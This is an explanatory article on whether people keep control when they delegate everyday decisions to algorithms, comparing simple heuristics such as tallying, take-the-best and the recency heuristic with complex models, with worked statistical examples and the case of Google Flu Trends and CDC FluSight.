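# Whether people can keep control over decisions they delegate to algorithms: simple rules and algorithmic recommendation in everyday life

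## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm

Algorithmic delegation means letting software advise on, narrow down, make or carry out a choice that belongs to a person. Strictly, an algorithm is any step-by-step procedure, such as a recipe, but in everyday speech the word mostly means software that recommends or decides. Factories and cockpits have used such software for decades. Its use in private life is more recent, as is the debate over whether people who rely on it still run their own affairs.

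In everyday life, a video site queues the next clip, a navigation app proposes a route to work, a dating app shows the profile of a stranger nearby, and an online shop recommends a pair of running shoes, which an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf) could then order. Software does part of the choosing each time, though not the same part. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a prominent critic of this way of living, says in *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about his 2022 book, that about 75 percent of the videos people watch on YouTube follow a recommendation. He gives no source for the figure there. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much of the choice those viewers gave up, since someone who picks the third of ten suggested clips is still making a choice.

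### Four degrees of delegation

Software *advises* when it suggests an answer and the person can still see the alternatives, as a map does when it highlights one route but shows the other roads. It *pre-selects* when it determines which options the person sees, as a dating app does with its stack of profiles. It *decides unless stopped* when it goes ahead by default, as a streaming service does when it starts the next video after a countdown. It *acts alone* when the person finds out afterwards, as when an agent with a standing instruction buys shoes overnight.

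Engineers have long drawn up scales like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. A presentation at the GSAW workshop (2020) describes the levels. At level 2 the computer helps with options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 5 it acts if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human stops it within a given time. From level 7 it acts first and informs the human later, if at all.

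Offering a pre-selected set of options is only level 2 on that scale, one step above no automation, yet it can shift a good deal of power. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, explains why with a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that selects the options can therefore gain real authority even where managers keep the right to make the final decision. The point extends fairly easily to private life. The user of a dating app says yes or no to every profile shown, but never learns whom the app left out.

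*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng and colleagues take one request, a study of the economic impact of generative AI, through all five levels with the same model and tools. An operator plans the work herself, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when she asks. A consultant leaves the planning and execution to the agent; she can pause it, comment and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly. Since the agent's ability is the same in both cases, they conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Software becoming good at a task therefore does not by itself explain why the person's part in it has shrunk, because someone also chose to reduce it.

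Some definitions of delegation are narrower, such as the one in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which involves a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability and would exclude mere advice. The wider sense suits everyday life better, because people gradually move from one degree of delegation to the next without any change in the software. A driver who has followed the app's suggestion every morning for a year has more or less stopped choosing the route. Responsibility remains with the driver, who arrives late if the road is blocked.

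### Simple rules, complex models and recommender systems

A *heuristic*, or simple rule, is a decision rule that by design ignores part of the available information. The economist Herbert Simon described one for choosing a house or a spouse, which is to set a standard and take the first candidate that meets it. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) add that people may follow such rules consciously or unconsciously. A *complex model* is a prediction method with many parameters fitted to data. Examples include a large regression, which gives each piece of information its own weight, and a neural network, which Gigerenzer calls a sophisticated form of regression. A *recommender system* is software that ranks items or people for a user by predicted response, such as the chance that she will click, reply or watch to the end. Most large recommenders contain complex models,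 but software that shows everybody this week's most popular film would also be a recommender, though a very simple one.

Heuristics are algorithms in the strict sense. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, show this with a rule for sorting heart-attack patients into high and low risk. It uses at most three yes/no questions, including whether the patient is older than 62.5 and whether the heart shows sinus tachycardia, an unusually fast rhythm. The rule can end after the first answer. It doesn't consider how far past 62.5 a patient is or add the answers up into a score. A nurse could apply it from memory, and a computer could apply it just as well. Discussions of "humans versus algorithms" thus tend to conflate two comparisons, one between people and software and one between simple and complex procedures.

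How well a procedure works depends heavily on the kind of situation. Under *risk*, all options, outcomes and probabilities are known, as in a lottery. Under *uncertainty*, some of them are not. The statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory of rational choice that covers only risk. His example of uncertainty was planning a picnic, because something unexpected can always happen. Choosing a partner or a career is closer to uncertainty than to risk.

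### How to catch a ball without calculating

Gigerenzer's favourite illustration is a baseball outfielder running for a high ball. The player could try to calculate where it will land. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) lists what the player would need to know to do this, including the ball's initial speed and angle, its mass and the air friction. Wind and spin matter too. Estimating these values accurately is harder than doing the arithmetic. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that leaves the bat at 30 metres per second and 45 degrees flies about 92 metres. A player who overestimates the speed by 5 percent will expect it to fly about 101 metres and will stand more than nine metres too far back.

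The *gaze heuristic* needs none of these quantities. When the ball is already high in the air, the player does the following:

1. Fix the eyes on the ball.
2. Start running.
3. Adjust the running speed so that the angle of gaze, between the line from eye to ball and the ground, stays constant.

If the angle stays constant, so does the ratio between the ball's height and its distance from the player. As the height falls to zero, the distance must too, so the player meets the ball without needing to know where it will land.

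If the ball is still rising, the third step changes, and the player runs so that the ball's image climbs at a constant rate. Suppose a player stands exactly where the ball will come down after a flight of T seconds, and the ball approaches at horizontal speed v. After t seconds its height above eye level is ½·g·t·(T − t), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and its horizontal distance is v·(T − t). Height divided by distance is the tangent of the angle of gaze. The unknown flight time cancels out, leaving g·t/(2v), which grows steadily. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) includes the same algebra. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the player, who must run back, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front and the player must run forward.

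Gigerenzer cites experiments in which players behave as the rule predicts. They catch the ball on the run, often along a slight arc, and even experienced players are bad at saying where a ball will land. Pilots use a version of the rule deliberately. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines in January 2009, the crew judged whether they could glide to an airport by watching whether it rose in the windshield, which would mean it was out of reach. It did, so they landed in the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The Sidewinder missile also steers by keeping an angle constant, another example of a simple rule that can run without a human.

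It is now less certain that outfielders' brains work this way. Aguado and López-Moliner had 12 volunteers (one was excluded for noisy eye-tracking) chase virtual footballs while varying the simulated gravity by 10 percent in either direction. A model that uses gravity and ball size to keep updating a prediction of the landing point matched the volunteers' running speeds a little better than the heuristic did, and only this model reproduced how their paths shifted with gravity. It also allows for curved paths, so the curved paths that Gigerenzer cites as evidence against calculation do not rule out prediction. The sample was small, the ball vanished before the catch, and the two models are almost indistinguishable under normal gravity. Following the heuristic will still get a fielder to the ball, but it is now weaker evidence that the mind avoids prediction.

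### Are rules of thumb errors or tools?

In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), Gigerenzer addresses both how well algorithms predict and who is in charge. He tells Behavioral Scientist that algorithms are excellent at chess, Go and industrial routines that do not change unexpectedly, but poor when human behaviour is involved or someone has to forecast the future. He calls this the stable-world principle. In the book, he also asks people to command their devices instead of "being remote-controlled" by them. In an excerpt, *From the Page*, Gigerenzer (2025) attacks what he calls technological paternalism. His example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who hoped that users would one day ask Google what to do tomorrow and which job to take.

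A person can accept either of these claims without the other. Someone might refuse to let Google pick a job even if Google picked well, while someone else might accept that software predicts human taste badly and still enjoy its film suggestions. Gigerenzer mostly argues the two together, saying that people surrender control to systems whose accuracy the sellers exaggerate. That argument is only as strong as the evidence on accuracy in each field, and "poor when human behaviour is involved" covers a great many fields.

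The opposing view grew out of experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began publishing in the 1970s. Participants broke the rules of logic and probability in regular ways, and the two psychologists attributed the errors to heuristics. For example, patients respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate, though both describe the same fact, as the philosopher Alejandro Hortal-Sánchez recounts in a 2026 article. If judgement fails this predictably, software that applies one rule every time seems like the solution. Kahneman eventually said, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible," a sentence Gigerenzer quotes in a note to his book as an example of what he rejects. Kahneman also objected to noise, the scatter in human judgements of the same case. According to *Kahneman a chatbot* (Nič, 2026), he said in 2023 that ChatGPT, unlike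 older algorithms, may answer the same question differently the second time, but is still far less noisy than people.

Research supports Kahneman's advice to "replace humans by algorithms." *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes the literature as showing that algorithms consistently decide more accurately than people, and cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes among others. Dawes's work also supports the case for simple rules. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton credit him with showing that a formula that gives every cue (a piece of information that helps predict something) the same weight can do almost as well as a regression with carefully fitted weights. It is consistent to believe that formulas beat experts and that simple formulas are often good enough, and Kahneman's advice leaves open which algorithm to use.

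The two sides agree more than their polemics suggest. *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025) notes that the early bias researchers were not necessarily calling heuristics bad. Gigerenzer and Brighton grant that these researchers repeatedly described heuristics as sometimes good and sometimes bad, but complain that virtually every experiment was designed to catch people breaking a rule. In the Swiss interview *Risikokompetenz*, Gigerenzer recommends logic and statistics wherever risks can be calculated.

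Kahneman's and Gigerenzer's schools disagree, first, about what makes a judgement good. Kahneman's school requires it to obey logic and probability theory, while Gigerenzer's requires it to achieve the person's goal in the world where she has to act. Hortal-Sánchez regards this as a disagreement about concepts that evidence alone cannot settle, which seems right. It also contributes to a dispute over whether governments should nudge people or educate them. The second disagreement is about whether heuristics save effort by giving up accuracy, as the conventional account holds. Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, even when the extra information takes no effort to get. This second question can be answered in any given case by scoring the forecasts, and it is the more useful one for a person deciding whether to trust an app.

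### Four conditions of control

A person cannot judge from an algorithm's accuracy alone whether she is still in control. Four conditions can serve as a working test for comparing cases. Each has support in some field that has dealt with delegation, but the combination is not an established standard.

1. *The person can tell how well the system does.* Otherwise she has no grounds for trusting it or for ceasing to. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that industrial accidents come less from too much automation than from too little feedback to the humans in charge.
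2. *The system serves the person's goal.* A very accurate system with another goal will take her somewhere else very efficiently. Economists have long warned that delegation becomes risky when objectives diverge and behaviour is costly to monitor, as *Behavioural feasible set* recalls.
3. *The person can correct errors in time.* Every system makes some. In *Risikokompetenz* Gigerenzer warns that firms which stop training experts often notice an algorithm's mistakes only once the damage is there.
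4. *The person can take the decision back.* Circumstances and preferences change, and a permission that nobody can withdraw is closer to a gift. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a proposal on AI agents that use people's online accounts, makes revocability part of the definition: without it, delegation begins to resemble handing over the account.

The conditions can fail separately. A navigation app may be designed for exactly what the driver wants, yet she may not know how good it is, because she never learns how long the other road would have taken. A buyer can return the running shoes even if the recommendation served only the shop. The third condition depends most on how much is delegated. When software only advises, the driver can reject a bad route before taking it, but once an agent has placed an order, the user has only the fourth condition to rely on.

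## Why a simple rule can predict better than a complex model

Gigerenzer claims that a forecaster can become more accurate by ignoring information, even free information. A forecasting method has to learn from a limited number of past cases how much weight each fact deserves, and it can get the weights wrong, for example by giving weight to a useless fact.

### Overfitting

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the problem with London's mean daily temperature in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 observations and fitted polynomials of various degrees to them. A polynomial's degree limits how often its curve can turn. A straight line has degree 1, and a curve of degree 12 can turn up to 11 times. The error on the sampled days shrank with every extra degree, but the error on new days shrank only up to degree 4 and then grew.

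Thirty temperatures contain a seasonal pattern and many chance variations, such as a warm week in February. A flexible curve fits both. The chance variations don't recur on other days, so fitting them makes the predictions worse. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. An overfitted model explains past data well but predicts new cases badly.

Researchers detect overfitting by testing a method on cases that weren't used to fit it. In *cross-validation*, they repeatedly split the data, fit the method to one part and test it on the rest. Yet Gigerenzer and Brighton cite an estimate that, in psychology alone, thousands of articles offered a good fit as the only evidence for a model.

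### Bias, variance and noise

Overfitting is one half of a trade-off that statisticians can write down exactly. Imagine applying the same method to many different samples of the same size. *Bias* is the gap between the average of the resulting predictions and the truth. *Variance* measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average from one sample to the next. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. For squared errors, the three add up:

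expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

In an invented example, a driver wants to know how long a new route to work takes on average. The true average is 30 minutes, and single trips vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, or a variance of 100. She could guess 34 minutes from the map and never revise the guess. It would always be 4 minutes too high, so its squared error would be 4² = 16. Or she could average the times of her first *n* trips. This average has no bias, because its errors would cancel out over many such samples, but it has a variance of 100/*n*.

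| Trips timed | Error of the fixed guess | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 16 | 14.3 |
| 25 | 16 | 4 |

The two methods do equally well when 100/*n* = 16, or *n* = 6.25. With six or fewer past trips, the driver does better with a guess that is certainly wrong than with an average that is right in the long run. With seven or more, the average does better. Whether a simple rule is better for a given task therefore depends partly on how many past cases there are.

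The table leaves out noise because the driver is estimating an average. If she wanted to predict tomorrow's trip, noise would add 100 to each method's error, and after five trips the totals would be 116 and 120. When outcomes are this noisy, a better method improves predictions only slightly, and she would need many trips to notice the difference.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with curves. They made up a temperature pattern that followed a degree-3 polynomial, added noise and drew samples of 30 observations. Degree-2 curves cannot match the true pattern, however much data is used to fit them. They still predicted better than degree-10 curves, which can match it, because the degree-10 curves varied so much from sample to sample.

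### When the world changes after the data come in

So far, the true average has stayed the same. Suppose that after the driver's 25th trip the city closes a lane, and the true average rises from 30 to 40 minutes. The average of her old trips now has a bias of 10 and a variance of 4, so its error is 104. Timing 1,000 trips before the closure would hardly have helped. The variance would have fallen to 0.1, but the bias would still be 10 and the error 100.1.

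The fixed guess of 34 minutes is now off by 6, which gives an error of 36, so it beats the old average, but only by luck. If the average had dropped to 24 minutes instead, the guess would have an error of 100 and the old average an error of 40. Dropping the old trips protects a rule against change in a way that simplicity does not. If the driver has made five trips since the closure, the average of all 30 trips has an error of about 73, while the average of the last five has an error of 20.

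Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, study how far back a forecaster should look. If the forecaster uses the latest *r* cases, the error from having few cases shrinks roughly as 1/√*r*, but the error from using outdated cases can grow in proportion to *r*. Earlier methods could balance the two only if given a limit on how fast the world was changing, which Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does not need. It starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window until the latest *r* cases differ from the latest 2*r* by more than chance would explain. They prove that the result is nearly as accurate as if the forecaster had known the speed of change in advance, provided that the cases are independent of each other. The method also works for linear regression, so a changing world is a reason to ignore old cases but does not by itself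 justify ignoring some of the facts about each case.

### Tallying and take-the-best

The two best-known simple rules in this debate ignore some of the facts about each case. Both use yes/no cues, such as whether a city has a major-league football team, to answer questions like which of two cities has more inhabitants.

*Tallying* ignores how much each cue matters:

1. Search: look up the cues in any order.
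2. Stopping: stop when there are no cues left.
3. Decision: choose the city that more cues favour, and guess if there is a tie.

*Take-the-best* ignores every cue after the first useful one:

1. Search: go through the cues in order of validity, the best first.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the cities differ.
3. Decision: choose the city that this cue favours, and guess if no cue tells the cities apart.

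*Cue validity* is the share of correct answers a cue gives when it gives any answer at all:

*v* = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

*R* is the number of past comparisons in which the cue pointed to the right city, and *W* is the number in which it pointed to the wrong one. Comparisons in which both cities have the feature, or neither has it, count toward neither.

Take five invented cities whose populations a person already knows:

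| City | Population | Football team | Airport | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 700,000 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 500,000 | no | yes | yes |
| D | 300,000 | yes | no | yes |
| E | 200,000 | no | yes | no |
| Right / wrong | | 5 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Validity | | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Five cities make ten pairs. A, B and D have a football team and C and E do not, so the cue distinguishes between the cities in six of the pairs. The city with the team is larger in five of those six, so the cue's validity is 5/6, or about 0.83. The exception is the pair of C and D, where C is larger.

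Now the person compares two new cities. X has a football team but no airport or university. Y has an airport and a university but no team. With take-the-best, she checks the football team first, finds that only X has one, stops and chooses X. With tallying, she counts one cue for X and two for Y and chooses Y. If both cities had a team, she would also choose Y with take-the-best, because she would check the airport next.

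Both rules amount to adding up weighted cues. In tallying, every cue has a weight of 1. Take-the-best gives the same answers as weights of 4, 2 and 1, because each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones. With these weights, X scores 4 and Y scores 2 + 1 = 3. A regression would estimate the weights from the five known cities and try to allow for overlap between the cues, since cities with an airport often have a university.

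Regression can arrive at weights of 1, 1, 1 or 4, 2, 1 if the data support them. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that practically all the rivals of take-the-best can reproduce any pattern of answers that it gives. Take-the-best thus has no advantage in bias and can predict better only through lower variance. They tested this by comparing take-the-best with a more laborious variant that recalculates the validity of each cue in light of the cues already consulted. Take-the-best predicted better than the variant in one artificial environment and worse in another. In both, variance accounted for almost all of the difference. Ignoring the overlap between cues can therefore improve or worsen predictions, depending on the environment.

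For tallying, they report some early findings of Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth on when equal weights do well. Three conditions favour them:

- *Low predictability.* The cues together explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome. The rest behaves like noise and pushes the estimated weights around.
- *Ten or fewer objects per cue.* A regression with many weights to estimate from few cases estimates them badly. The table above has five cities and three cues, fewer than two cities per cue.
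- *Correlated cues.* If airports and universities nearly always come together, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 predict about as well as 0.5 and 0.5, so there is little to gain from finding the exact split. It is also hard to find, because few cities have one without the other.

Such conditions are common in everyday life, but the numbers are rough guides. Nothing dramatic happens at the eleventh object per cue.

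### Testing the stable-world principle

In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) generalises from findings like these. His stable-world principle, as stated there, is that complex algorithms need a stable, well-defined situation and large amounts of data to do best. He adds that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce.

The principle combines several conditions that need not occur together. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, a 2025 paper on medical AI, separates two of them: the situation has to be predictable from what one can observe, and it must not change unexpectedly. A third is having enough data. Scarce data increase the variance part of the error, unpredictability adds noise and also makes any weights harder to estimate, and unexpected change introduces bias because the old data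 no longer fit the situation.

Too little data and outdated data need different remedies. A rare disease may have taken the same course for a century, but a hospital may have seen only 30 cases of it. A simple rule could well predict best there until a hundred hospitals pool their records. A video platform has billions of viewing records, but a new fad can make last month's records misleading. More of those records won't help, but newer ones will, and a complex model that the platform retrains every night may predict well.

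Gigerenzer advises reducing complexity and ignoring past data in fast-changing environments. The argument about old data supports ignoring the past, as his favourite rule of this kind does by predicting that next week's flu cases will equal this week's. Reducing complexity needs a further reason. If only the last few weeks are still relevant, the useful sample can be small even when the archive is large, and small samples favour simple methods. This reason doesn't apply when the last few weeks contain a million relevant cases.

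Much of the evidence for simple rules concerns only small samples. Gigerenzer distinguishes *out-of-sample* prediction, which tests a method on held-back cases from the same population, from *out-of-population* prediction, which forecasts a future where conditions may have changed. He counts only the second as real prediction. But the tests that made take-the-best and tallying famous used cross-validation, so by his own standard they took place in a stable world and cannot show that either rule copes with change. If a football league moved its clubs to small towns, people using take-the-best to judge which of two cities is larger would go wrong at once, because they would stop at the misleading cue without checking any others.

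Gigerenzer also imagines a parent deciding whether to let a child swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundred children, there has been one accident in the river, while a dozen have fallen from trees. Yesterday, a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. One more accident barely changes the record, which still favours the river. Gigerenzer argues that a parent who used Bayesian updating, which means revising a belief in proportion to new evidence, would let the child swim, and that the parent does better to rely on the latest news and ignore the past.

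The parent's choice is sensible, but the example doesn't show that ignoring data is best. Updating favours the river only if the calculation assumes that the river cannot have changed. If the parent initially thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that a crocodile had moved in, the neighbour's report makes it nearly certain, because such a death would be very unlikely otherwise. The parent also needs the old record to know how dangerous the trees are. If a dozen children had fallen from trees last week, staying at home might be better.

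### The Bayesian reply

The strongest objection to "ignore information" accepts that simple rules often win but disputes the reason. With five trips timed before the lane closure, the driver's fixed guess had an error of 16 and her average an error of 20, so ignoring the trips was better than relying on them fully. Giving them some weight would have been better still. If she gives the average a weight of *w* and the guess a weight of 1 − *w*, the error is (1 − *w*)² · 16 + *w*² · 100/*n*, where *n* is the number of trips. With five trips the best weight is about 0.44 and the error falls to 8.9, roughly half that of either method. With 25 trips the best weight is 0.8 and the error is 3.2, against 4 for the average alone.

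Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, prove something similar for tallying and take-the-best. In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts from a *prior*, which expresses what she considers plausible before she sees the data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to move her. A common method called ridge regression has a prior built into it. It picks the cue weights *w* that minimise

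‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + θ‖*w*‖²

Here *X* holds the cues and *y* the outcomes of past comparisons. The first term measures how badly the weights fit those comparisons, and the second grows with the size of the weights. If θ is zero, the formula is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero, which is equivalent to a stronger prior belief that they are small.

Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the forecaster knows which way each cue points, for example that having a football team is never a sign of a smaller city. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink, but the ratios between them approach 1. Only the ratios affect which of two cities scores higher, so equal tiny weights lead to the same choices as weights of 1. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the method is the same as tallying, and the past data have no influence on it.

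Take-the-best can be derived from a second model, whose prior suppresses only the information about how the cues overlap. When this prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on that cue's validity. A forecaster who then follows the single strongest signal makes the same choices as she would with take-the-best. With no prior, this model also becomes ordinary regression.

Regression and the simple rules are therefore two ends of one scale, and there is no reason to expect the best method to be at either end. In simulations on the 20 data sets that had established the reputation of simple rules, a prior of medium strength always predicted best. Regression even beat tallying when both methods were given the direction of each cue in advance. Parpart and colleagues explain that regression then could not get the directions wrong, which suggests that such mistakes caused much of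 its trouble with small samples. They conclude that simple rules succeed because they work like strong priors that happen to suit many real situations, and that discarding information is in principle never optimal.

"In principle" matters here because the proof requires a correct prior. The driver could find the best weight of 0.44 only if she knew that her guess was off by 4, and then she would hardly need to time any trips. Weighting the guess and the average badly can be worse than ignoring the guess. With 25 trips and equal weights, her error is 5, while the plain average has an error of 4. Parpart and colleagues also chose the best strength from the test results, whereas a forecaster has to choose it beforehand.

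Gigerenzer's side would likely answer with an argument from Neth and Gigerenzer's *Heuristics* (2015). They hold that when some options or consequences are unknown, statistical optimisation by definition cannot find the best solution. A solution is then "optimal" only within the model, which may not match the world. That is correct, but it also means nobody can show that a simple rule gives the best answer, only that it beat certain rivals. And the outcomes in those 20 data sets are known, so anyone can score the methods.

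### What is left of "less is more"

Two of the three researchers behind the Bayesian reply later built simple rules into regression. In *Robust priors for regularized regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020) object that pulling every weight towards zero is a strange starting point, since nobody would assume that the quality of a new house has nothing to do with its builders' experience. They first fit tallying or take-the-best to the data, then run a regression with a penalty for departing from that result. When data are scarce, the regression stays close to the simple rule, but it can move away as more data arrive. With 50 training comparisons from each of the same 20 data sets, this method predicted well at every penalty strength they tried, while ridge regression got worse as the pull towards zero became strong. A badly chosen penalty does less harm when the worst result is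 a sensible rule of thumb.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) similarly argues that a model can be as flexible as one likes if it has a built-in preference for simple solutions. He simulated three kinds of data and fitted each with a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that rises with the degree of each term. The penalty keeps the higher-degree terms small unless they improve the fit enough to outweigh it. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two for every amount of data. Overfitting depends less on how many parameters a model has than on how they are constrained, and the London curve of degree 12 had no such penalty.

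This also helps explain *double descent*, which at first seemed to contradict the textbooks. As a model grows, its error on new cases often peaks at about the size where it can just reproduce every training case, then falls again. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the decomposition into bias and variance still holds. Beyond the peak, a very large model can match the training cases in many ways, and a suitable rule for choosing among them can reduce the variance again. According to the same text, larger models do not always do better.

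Gigerenzer and Brighton define less-is-more as the existence of a point beyond which more information or computation lowers accuracy, regardless of the effort involved. Such a point clearly exists for some methods, including ordinary regression on a small sample. It depends on the method rather than on information itself, since a method with a suitable prior can keep using more information without harm. But someone has to supply that prior, either by choosing it or by using a model pre-trained on many other data tables. A person with 20 past cases and no statistician may therefore be well advised to tally.

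Tallying has another advantage that the Bayesian reply doesn't address. Anyone can redo the comparison of X and Y on paper and see which cue decided it, but few people could do this for a regression with a moderately strong prior. Someone who cares about control may therefore reasonably prefer the tally even if the regression is right slightly more often. They can also use the tally to check an app. If the app predicts no better than a rule they could apply in their head, they have no reason, at least on grounds of accuracy, to let it decide.

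## What happened when simple rules and complex models were compared

Researchers have compared simple rules with complex models in tests involving flu forecasts, lapsed customers, savings, jokes and elections. The simple rules often did well, but in several cases the complex model was weak or the rule used information that the model lacked.

### Google Flu Trends against "same as last week"

People who catch the flu look up their symptoms, so a surge in such searches could reveal an outbreak before doctors report it. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used this idea to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. A government agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), publishes the official figures every Friday for the previous week.

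Google's engineers chose 45 search terms out of 50 million and fitted a formula to CDC flu figures from 2003 to 2007. In a test on data from 2007 to 2008, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) warn in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that correlation hides constant errors. Guesses of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15, though each guess is 10 too low.

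Google had fitted the formula behind Google Flu Trends to years in which flu came in winter, and the service missed the swine flu outbreak of spring 2009. Its engineers responded by increasing the number of search terms to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50 percent. After two more revisions, Google closed the service in 2015.

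Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, compared Google's estimates with the *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. If *o* is the official figure and *p* the prediction for week *t*, then

*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁

The rule has no parameters to fit. Over all the weeks with Google estimates, from March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google. Flu accounted for about 1.8 percent of doctor visits in an average week, so Google's average error was about a fifth of the quantity it was estimating. The rule was also closer than Google in most weeks in each of the CDC's ten U.S. regions.

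This comparison makes the rule look slightly better than it was. The CDC revises its figures as late reports come in, and the test used the final versions, which nobody had at the time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran the test with the figures as first published, though these are missing for some summer weeks.

| Method | Mean error, final figures | Mean error, first-published figures |
|---|---|---|
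| Predict zero every week | 1.8 | 1.94 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Same as last week | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Two-parameter regression | about 0.20 | 0.24 |

The regression in the last row predicts *a* + *b* × last week's figure and re-estimates *a* and *b* every week. The recency heuristic uses the same formula with *a* fixed at 0 and *b* at 1. With first-published figures, the regression had the smaller average error, but its error in the median week was 1.2 times that of the heuristic. The regression must have avoided some of the heuristic's larger errors.

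The rule also needs the official report that Google was trying to anticipate. CDC publishes the figure for each Sunday-to-Saturday week on the Friday of the next week, so the rule's estimate for a week isn't ready until that week's Friday. Google updated its estimate daily. On a Tuesday, the newest official figure described a week that had ended ten days earlier, so someone who wanted to know about the current week had only Google's estimate or the rule applied to older data.

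In Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, Gigerenzer presents the result as support for his advice to simplify and ignore the past when conditions change. He notes that flu viruses keep changing and that many people searched for swine flu out of curiosity. But Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried a seasonal version of their rule, which predicts the same figure as a year earlier. It is just as simple and also uses a single data point, yet its error was 0.73, almost twice Google's. The recency heuristic did well because its one data point was recent. A Google forecaster who compared each estimate with the official figure a few days later would have seen the estimates overshoot week after week and could have corrected for that.

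Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, made such a correction after the fact. They argue that critics judged the service against a goal it never had, since Google meant it to supplement official reports. They fed a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) the official figures for the latest three weeks along with Google's estimates, including the one for the current week. Over four seasons between 2010 and 2015, the combined model had a mean squared error of 0.215, compared with 0.382 for Google's estimates alone and 0.301 for a statistical forecast from the official figures alone.

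These averages leave out the 2012–13 season, when Google overshot most. Google's error that season was 5.753, the combination's was 0.617, and that of the official figures alone was 0.431. Adding Google's estimates to the official figures therefore increased the error, but far less than relying on Google alone. Kandula and Shaman also call their corrected estimates more accurate than CDC's first reports, but their error figures do not support this. For 2013–14, they list an error of 0.083 for the first reports and 0.221 for the corrected estimates. Their main result has independent support. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) added Google's estimates to past flu levels and cut the error on new weeks by 16.0 to 52.7 percent.

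### Flu forecasting after Google

Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that beating one failed product is little evidence about complex models in general. Katsikopoulos and colleagues criticised the standard epidemic models, which divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, but did not test their rule against them. Their rule also predicted only a single number each week, but a hospital planning its beds needs to know how bad the week could get.

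FluSight, a flu forecasting contest that the CDC has run nearly every year since 2013, meets most of these objections. University, company and government teams submit forecasts each week before the outcome is known. Since 2021 they have forecast hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead, giving ranges as well as single numbers. The official baseline is "same as last week" with a margin of uncertainty. A model that scores below 1 did better than this baseline.

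Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that six of 23 models beat the baseline, which repeats last week's number, in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. Both counts include CDC's own combined forecast. On a scale where the baseline scores 1 and lower is better, the best model of 2021–22 scored 0.74, but several scored above 1.5. A health department that season would probably have done better using last week's number than picking a complex model at random. In 2023–24, the baseline beat only nine of 28 models, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

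The trend fits the argument about sample size. Hospitals did not have to report flu admissions until February 2022, so the first teams had hardly any data on what they were forecasting. The flu also came in two waves that season, with a late peak. By 2023, teams had two full seasons of data. But many teams had also joined or left, and three seasons are not enough to separate the causes.

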